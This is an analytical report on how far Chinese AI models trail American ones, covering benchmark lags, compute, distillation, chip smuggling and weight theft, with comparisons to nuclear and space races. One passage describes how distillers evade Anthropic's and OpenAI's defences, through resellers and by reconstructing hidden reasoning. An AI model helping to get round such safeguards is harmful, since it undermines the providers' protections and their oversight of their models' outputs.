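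The joint test does not give the lag in months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate from the UK institute that the best open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, match closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The estimate concerns cyber tasks, though NDTV presents it as a general gap. It is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

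These delays are short for such large differences in score. On the browser test, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks and Mythos Preview earned 57%, but CAISI puts GLM-5.2 fewer months behind in cyber than overall. This is probably because the leaders' cyber ability rose very steeply in early 2026, so a follower even a few months behind was much less capable.

### Why some rankings show a gap of about 3%

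In October 2026 several newspapers reported that Chinese models were only 3% behind US models. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, the figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service. Its earlier estimates were 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The 3% figure is based on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a separate estimate from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed".

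The Stanford figure most likely comes from a preference ranking, in which people give a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they like better, and the organisers turn the votes into chess-style ratings. Kimi K3 topped one of these rankings, Arena's coding leaderboard, in the same month that the British and American institutes found it well behind on cyber tasks. Both results can be right, because voters mostly judge answers they can read or try out quickly, and few would test a model on something like a 20-hour attack on a company network. On everyday requests, several models may be good enough that style decides the vote.

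A percentage of a rating is also a poor measure of distance, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose the leader has 1,500 points on a chess-style scale and the follower has 2.7% fewer, or about 1,460. People would prefer the leader's answer in about 56% of comparisons. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in the votes. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, but that percentage is equally arbitrary.

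LiveBench scores are percentages of a fixed maximum. Scores of 81.1 and 83.4 are both high, and they show only that the two models do about equally well on LiveBench's own mix of questions. Measuring the lag in months would require knowing how long ago an American model first scored 81.1.

Even a lag measured in months can change several-fold with the choice of tests. The blogger scaling01 finds Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, using a score that the blogger calculated from early results. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index was on agent tasks (where a model takes actions with software tools) and short coding problems, which are commercially useful and easy for developers to practise on. The ECI gives more credit for success on difficult benchmarks, so it is the better guide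 to who is close to AGI, though the Artificial Analysis index may be more useful to a business choosing which model to buy.

### The readings of October and November 2026

By late November the headlines had reversed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could soon trail by up to nine months. The article credits Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, with a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Epoch AI with an estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It names no source for the nine-month figure, which is a guess about how large the gap would become if American companies' defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further.

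The article also gives current Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The scores alone can't show how much further behind the Chinese developers had fallen since the summer, when Kimi K3 ranked third, because two things had changed at once. American companies had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks. Chinese models do worse on some of the benchmarks it added.

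Chinese experts tend to estimate shorter lags. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since narrowed to two or three months. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, called the countries' models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but said the Chinese models had weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. His description fits CAISI's results quite well.

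Most measurements that cover many subjects and express the lag in time put it between four and eight months. They show no consistent trend. The UK institute's cyber estimate fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's open-weight average rose slightly, and using a different rule or set of tests could shift an estimate by one or two months. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations kept showing China months behind while American commentators kept describing it as catching up.

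### Unreleased models and faster progress

All these estimates of the lag cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, and companies sometimes keep their best systems private for much longer. Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public benchmark results and warns that its figures may therefore understate the gap.

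If a US company privately has a model far better than its public ones, the score gap is larger than outsiders can see, but the backward-looking lag may not change, because the follower's level is still one that the leader passed some months ago. scaling01 found this with Kimi K3, which was so far below Mythos Preview that including the stronger model made no difference to the backward-looking estimate. The measured lag understates the true one only to the extent that American companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing a model. The same article suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the lag.

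The other difficulty is that the same lead in months doesn't always mean the same gap in ability. One common measure of ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months. At that pace, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the follower can (2^(7/4)). If the length doubled every year, the same lead would mean tasks only 1.5 times as long. If AI systems sped up their own development until the length doubled every two months, as in a milder version of Bostrom's example, the leader's tasks would be 11 times as long.

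## By what routes does capability reach the followers?

Chinese models trail American ones by months, although Chinese developers have perhaps a tenth of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the maker of the GLM models) combined. The lag is short partly because the frontier moves so fast that even a large compute gap may put followers little more than a year behind. The rest of the explanation is what followers get from the leaders.

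### What a compute lead is worth in months

Effective compute is a developer's computing power multiplied by how much its methods get out of each operation. If a developer quadruples its computing power in a year and makes its methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises 12-fold. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a follower has equally good methods but R times less computing power. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader's effective compute was R times smaller, so its lag is

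months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g).

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates from past trends that the 16-fold US advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The formula gives the same lead for R = 16 if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (12 × 2.77 / 2.56). The institute also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own experiments, that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the observed lead.

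Because the formula uses logarithms, halving the lead is equivalent to reducing the ratio from 16 to its square root, 4. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and writes about risks from AI, likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary, and estimates of growth vary even more. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the compute advantage at nine to one.

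| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Lead from a 9-fold advantage | Lead from a 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 19 months | 24 months |
| 13-fold | 10 months | 13 months |
| 25-fold | 8 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 8 months |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) says in a separate report that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. If computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year, as world chip sales do, effective compute grows 25-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of AI, gives a higher estimate of efficiency gains. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the data are averaged. At 60-fold, a nine-to-one compute advantage amounts to a lead of about six months, and efficiency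 gains alone would explain how followers catch up, without distillation. That conclusion is probably too strong, because some of the models in the data may have learned from stronger ones, so the efficiency figure may already include part of the effect of distillation.

The separate IFP report also estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives the United States a lead of about eight months. It cites a "US industry estimate" that the lead would be about seven months longer without distillation. These figures are hard to reconcile with its figure for efficiency. If efficiency alone rises tenfold a year, a tenfold compute advantage is worth at most 12 months, so the 15-month lead without distillation would require Chinese methods to be worse as well.

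The formula assumes that both sides have the same methods at the same time. A follower that couldn't learn the leader's methods would be further behind than the table shows.

### Published methods, rediscovery and staff

Followers can read a rival's papers or work out from a product how its makers probably built it. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day the academic team published its own, so the team had built RoseTTAFold without the details of AlphaFold 2's design.

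OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10^25. Epoch has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

Just learning that something works can help a follower a great deal. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The source said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT hadn't convinced its chief executive that language models were a good bet.

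Followers can also buy some of what the leaders use. ChinaTalk notes that leading developers pay a premium for the newest data sets and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored). Months later, suppliers often sell the same material more widely and for far less.

Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, but many move to the leaders. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay. This may be changing. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more and more of them are staying there to work.

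Epoch AI doubts that these routes could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. US companies can also read Chinese papers, and an idea that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow the gap. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy other companies' experimental results.

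Secrecy can slow this route but probably can't close it. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, but IFP describes the industry's recent disclosure as minimal. Even so, a company that sells a new kind of product still reveals that such a product works. Restricting the movement of researchers could easily hurt the United States more than China, because US companies depend on so many researchers from China.

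### Distillation

Leading developers increasingly train their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches to a problem and the training program rewards those that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that US companies spend more than half of their computing on this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains its model on a stronger model's worked answers, a method called distillation, avoids much of this computing.

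DeepSeek tried this with its own R1. It had the model produce 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and used them to train smaller models, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
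|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has about a fifth of the teacher's active parameters. It kept nearly all of the teacher's score on MATH but lost almost a third of the score on GPQA. Distillation therefore saves a lot of compute on a narrow skill, but less on broad ability. Epoch AI estimates the savings on broad ability from two cases. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of the process. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet voters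 preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These votes are weak evidence, for the same reasons as the preference rankings of Chinese models.

Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, which would greatly narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The fourfold gain in the IFP estimate is within that range. One reason to expect a limit is that a student model trained only on worked answers still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of task.

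Researchers disagree about how much imitation helps with the later stage of reinforcement learning. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, warns that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned, and that distillation may not help reinforcement learning at all. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that each makes the other more effective. On its account, a model that has first imitated good answers can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones, and developers can use the result to train a stronger base model next time. This seems plausible, but the follower has to run the reinforcement learning on its own chips, so the shortage of compute would still limit it.

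### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released. Anthropic alleged that the three companies had used over 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these, mostly about coding, to MiniMax. Epoch AI had worked from a lower figure of 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, those would supply 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in its experiment with R1. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

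Several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation is behind their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that when US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard method of development. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Fudan University (2026), in a memo on the dispute, says Anthropic has elevated the matter to one of national security.

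Anthropic counted the messages itself, and it has an interest in the outcome. It publicly urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up, and it wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. But there is independent evidence that distillation is common. For the article in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found companies and universities using US models to write training material for Chinese ones, and software companies automating the process. Distillation isn't illegal, so the complaint is mainly about breaking the providers' terms of service and using false accounts.

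The number of messages doesn't show how much a model improved. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. Brookings says the campaigns are serious but don't fully explain China's progress, and points to original Chinese research that American researchers recognise. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and comparisons of characteristic words suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is cautious about such clues, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's data.

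ByteDance may provide a better test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. According to another, Zhang thought that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to pull ahead. If the company keeps to the ban, its results should show roughly how well a rich Chinese developer can do without distilling American models.

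### Open-weight releases

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its capability at once and can train it further. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so capability spreads this way mostly from China. The Decoder reports that Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight model. For a country with no frontier developer, downloading an open-weight model is by far the cheapest way to get one that is a few months behind the best.

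Running a large model is harder than downloading it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the best overall, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. An organisation with a single server is therefore further behind than the usual figure of four months implies.

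Nobody can recall an open model after its release, but companies can stop releasing new ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta later planned a closed one. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. A government could make that decision for its own companies, so whether followers keep getting new models this way depends mainly on the Chinese government and a few Chinese firms.

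### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capability without any training, whereas distillation requires training and transfers only some of the capability. The thief still needs chips to run the model. IFP says that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. If a US company built a model that could do AI research unaided, a foreign state would have a strong motive to steal it, because the state could use it to develop the next model.

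How much theft has contributed so far is unclear, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. Stolen methods are even harder to trace, since an employee can pass on an idea in conversation. Weights are easier to protect than ideas because they are large files that a company can keep in a few places. IFP cites RAND estimates that a data centre built to resist the most capable states would cost $37 million to $50 million as a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million at the scale of a business. That is little compared with what the leading developers spend, but such a centre would only run models. Securing the much larger training sites, where many employees need access, would be harder.

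### Smuggled and rented chips

A follower needs chips to use what it learns. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Malaysia was probably one route, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In another case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with those of an invented brand.

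Huawei obtained even more computing power by getting around the rules on manufacturing. RAND reports that the company acquired about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) from TSMC in breach of US export rules. These were equivalent to roughly 1 million H100s. RAND wrote in May 2025 that even the highest estimates of chip smuggling were in the tens of thousands, so estimates have changed a great deal in a short time.

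A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad doesn't need to bring them into China. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They brought suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

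According to IFP, these routes and legal sales explain why the United States has only ten times as much AI compute as China, although it and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, raising a tenfold advantage to 50- to 100-fold would add about 7.5 to 11 months to the lead. Access to foreign chips may therefore help China at least as much as distillation does. IFP itself expects an advantage of over 100-fold to add several months to the lead, and thinks that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation might together extend it to over two years. The lead would not grow this much immediately, because China would keep the chips it already has.

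Governments can partly close this route. After Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, though buyers may have found other routes.

### The tightening of late 2026

By November 2026 the US government was restricting rented chips and the leading companies were trying to stop distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation among the routes by which capability spreads from the United States, because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively fixable.

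Early signs suggest that the chip rules have had an effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg found unused computing capacity in Asian data centres that had served Chinese customers. But developers built the models on sale in November largely with chips and data they had obtained earlier, so measurements of the lag can't yet show what the rules have done.

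Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. It says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data as a result, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and a fall in data collected doesn't mean an equal fall in what Chinese models learn. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would still leave more than twice the amount in DeepSeek's experiment.

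Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. They also found that student models trained on these reconstructions improve greatly.

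Hiding the reasoning works least well for programming. A customer who uses Claude to write software has to receive the code, and can usually see which files it edited and which tests it ran. A Chinese developer can copy those actions, check the code by running it, and then continue training with reinforcement learning. In ChinaTalk's judgment, Chinese developers have copied most in coding and are closest to the Americans there. Most AI research is software work, so a follower that can keep copying this way also gets help developing its next model.

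## How long did the first builders of nuclear weapons and satellites stay ahead?

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones partly because they could read papers, buy access to models and train on those models' answers. No country could copy the first atomic bomb this way. The United States built it in secret, hid the project from its Soviet ally and became more secretive after the war. Even so, its monopoly lasted just over four years. After that the weapon spread much more slowly, and only eight countries have ever openly tested one.

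| State | First nuclear test | Time after the first US test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14 years 7 months |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19 years 3 months |
| India | 18 May 1974 | 28 years 10 months |
| Pakistan | 28 May 1998 | 52 years 10 months |
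| North Korea | 9 October 2006 | 61 years 3 months |

Israel is one of today's nine nuclear states. Outsiders believe it has had nuclear weapons since about 1967, but it has never openly tested one or admitted to having any. South Africa had built nuclear weapons by 1982 and dismantled them around 1989.

The date of a test shows when a state chose to explode a bomb, which may be years after it became able to. India tested again in May 1998, 24 years after its first test, and Pakistan held its first test 15 days after the last of India's. A bomb can't be built in 15 days, so Pakistan must already have been able to test and been waiting for a reason to do so.

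### Hydrogen bombs, satellites and Bostrom's table

A hydrogen bomb can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The United States tested a prototype in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first megaton-range hydrogen bomb about three years later, in 1955. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968. China overtook France, which had tested its first atomic bomb more than four years before China did.

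The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed four months later. That is too little time to copy something as complicated as a rocket, so the Americans must have been well on the way already. Barnhart (2022), in *The Dynamics of Prestige Races*, argues that the two sides were competing largely for prestige, and that political scientists often misread the space race as an extension of the arms race. A state that wants prestige has a strong reason to respond quickly to a rival's success, while states outside the contest have much less reason to spend the money.

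Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the dates for nuclear weapons, satellites and three other Cold War technologies. The table below rearranges his figures to show the second and third states to develop each one. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, and a MIRV is a missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target.

| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's gap between them | Third, and years after the first |
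|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union | 49 months | United Kingdom, 7 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union | 36 months | United Kingdom, 5 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States | 4 months | France, 8 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States | 1 month | China, 42 |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union | 4 months | United Kingdom, 9 |
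| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union | 60 months | United Kingdom, 9 |

Bostrom's years for the atomic bomb match the record of tests. Some of his other figures depend on what counts as having the technology. He dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, about nine months after the American one, but his gap of 36 months fits the Soviet test of 1955. The 1953 device used some fusion but was much weaker than the 1955 one. His one-month gap in human spaceflight counts an American flight that did not reach orbit. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut. His ICBM dates seem to be for missiles in service, because the Soviet Union had flown one by 1957 and used a version of it to launch its first satellite.

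Bostrom infers from these six gaps that a typical lag is a few months to a few years. He argues that if AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks, which is shorter than a typical lag, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If the transition took many years or decades, several projects would go through it together. He also expects lags to have a minimum length, because a rival that has bet on the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

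Six cases are too few to establish what is typical, and they are not a random sample. Bostrom chose technologies that both superpowers considered important, so each had a rich and determined runner-up. The gaps between the first and second states indicate how long a leader can expect to stay ahead of such a rival, but little about other states. For an agreement between two leaders, the third state's delay matters more than the second's. In this small sample, the third state succeeded between five and 42 years after the first.

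The measured lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones is roughly four to eight months, which is closer to the gap between the first Soviet and American satellites than to the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. One likely reason is that American and Chinese developers, like the two space programmes, were working on the same technology at the same time.

### What set the pace

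A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making it takes large industrial plants. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of them construction workers or plant operators. By October 1945 it had cost nearly $2 billion, or about $34 billion in today's money.

Spies inside the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union time, but it is hard to tell how much, because the Soviet government was also running a crash programme. Britain began with a good deal of knowledge obtained legitimately, since its scientists had done some of the earliest research and worked with the Americans during the war. When the United States stopped sharing after 1945, the British had to work out for themselves how to manufacture and detonate a bomb. Despite what they already knew, they tested theirs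 three years after the Soviet Union because their effort was smaller.

Political choice mattered more as more states became able to build nuclear weapons. France relied mostly on its own research, and the diplomatic tension of the 1956 Suez Crisis was part of its motive. For later states, the lag behind the United States is a poor measure of technical difficulty, because a country that tests a bomb 50 years after the United States did has usually not been trying for that whole time.

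### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the US government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy still gave. It hired two young physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons work, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. A third later replaced one of them. The laboratory named the project the "Nth Country Experiment" after a worry at the time that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb.

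The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid anything classified. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, so that facial expressions would not reveal that they were on the right track. The physicists finished in about three years. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, one of the physicists later recalled being told that the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

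Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, writes that the report on the experiment drew wide attention in 2003 because it was an official study indicating that essentially no secrets remained in the design of nuclear weapons. But the physicists in the experiment never built the bomb they designed. They estimated that the main expense would be producing the plutonium, in plants that would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still describes access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

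The experiment is limited evidence that knowledge no longer mattered. The laboratory chose its recruits strictly, and the official who edited the report doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. A paper design also leaves out the practical skill that people gain by making things and working alongside experts. The three physicists said they could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

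Unlike the wartime scientists, they did have the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built. Followers in AI have the same advantage whenever a leader shows that a new method works.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so in principle only one state had to give it up. The United States offered to do so in the Baruch Plan. As Bostrom recounts, the plan would have given a United Nations agency control of nuclear technology and the mining of uranium and thorium. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment.

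Stalin rejected the plan. He saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Soviet Union was also three years from building a bomb, so accepting would have meant giving up a weapon it would soon have and submitting to supervision by an agency its rivals could control.

The United States might instead have tried to keep its monopoly by force. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured launching or threatening a first strike. It is doubtful that this would have worked at the time, since the United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945. A commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group on Bostrom's book pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would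 probably have survived losing a few cities.

Having a sole leader therefore did not make agreement easy. The leader could make an offer, but the runner-up had to believe it would be safer with the agreement than with its own weapon. Twenty years later, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, they did agree that nobody else should have any. This is only one case, and the two governments deeply distrusted each other for many other reasons. But it counts against the idea that a large American lead in AI would by itself make a bargain with China easier.

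### Why there are nine nuclear states and not 25

In March 1963, when four states had tested a bomb, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. By the end of that decade there were probably seven, and today there are nine.

Kennedy was much closer to the truth about who would be able to build the bomb. According to a 2004 United Nations report, at least 40 states had the industry and science to make nuclear weapons at fairly short notice if the legal and political constraints disappeared. That was more than his highest figure, but most of the states that gained the ability didn't build weapons.

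#### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known explanation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes it as an exchange in which the nuclear states shared civilian technology and the others promised not to acquire weapons. The first American and Soviet draft, agreed by the end of 1966, banned passing nuclear weapons technology to new states but offered no such exchange. Many states without weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Several of them were close to being able to build a bomb, so their refusal would have mattered.

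Washington and Moscow revised the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The nuclear states also promised to give up their own weapons eventually, but set no date.

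Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to explain why a leader might share technology rather than pay the others to stay out of the race. In the model, a follower that takes money and stops its own research falls further behind every year, until it can no longer threaten the leader and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the agreement.

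In some versions of the model, a deal between leader and follower works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is very close would rather race, which seems to describe Stalin in 1946, while a leader far in front has no need to share. The authors think the treaty worked because several states were close enough to the bomb to be worth buying off, but most were not close enough to insist on having it.

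Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb and was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. But Swango also reports that both non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies demanded something in return for signing, so the promise of assistance helped to win their signatures, whatever Washington intended.

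#### How much each part did

Civilian nuclear help may have both encouraged and discouraged the spread of weapons. Several studies find that states that received it were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, since much of the knowledge has both civilian and military uses. One of these studies also finds that states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Neither finding establishes causation, because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for reactors, and those that have decided against one lose little by signing.

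After India's 1974 nuclear test showed the risk of giving nuclear help without firm conditions, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. According to Stafford and Trager, later research found that the prospect of receiving civilian technology persuaded some states to join. Such controls work only while a few suppliers have something that others can't easily make.

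Security guarantees gave some capable states another reason not to build nuclear weapons. A country under an American "nuclear umbrella" could expect the United States to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey still host American nuclear bombs. But Britain and France were also American allies and built their own nuclear weapons, so a guarantee was not enough for a government that wanted independence.

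The simplest explanation is that most states never wanted the weapon. *Some examples of technology timelines*, a forum post, counts 34 countries that tried to get the bomb, nine of them successfully. The number probably includes some that did little more than explore the idea. Even by this broad count, about 160 of the 193 UN members never tried, and the treaty prohibited something most of them weren't going to do.

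That leaves roughly 25 states that showed some interest and don't have the bomb today. The treaty, the controls and the guarantees must have had most of their effect on these states, but the evidence doesn't let us separate their effects precisely. The treaty probably helped most where a state was willing to go without the bomb as long as its neighbours did too, because inspections gave it some assurance about them. It did little to stop a government determined to have the weapon. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

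### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who expect AI to be decisive in war often compare it with nuclear weapons. Situational Awareness calls the military advantage from superintelligence "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Nobody can test that claim yet, but we can compare how the two technologies are made and how they spread.

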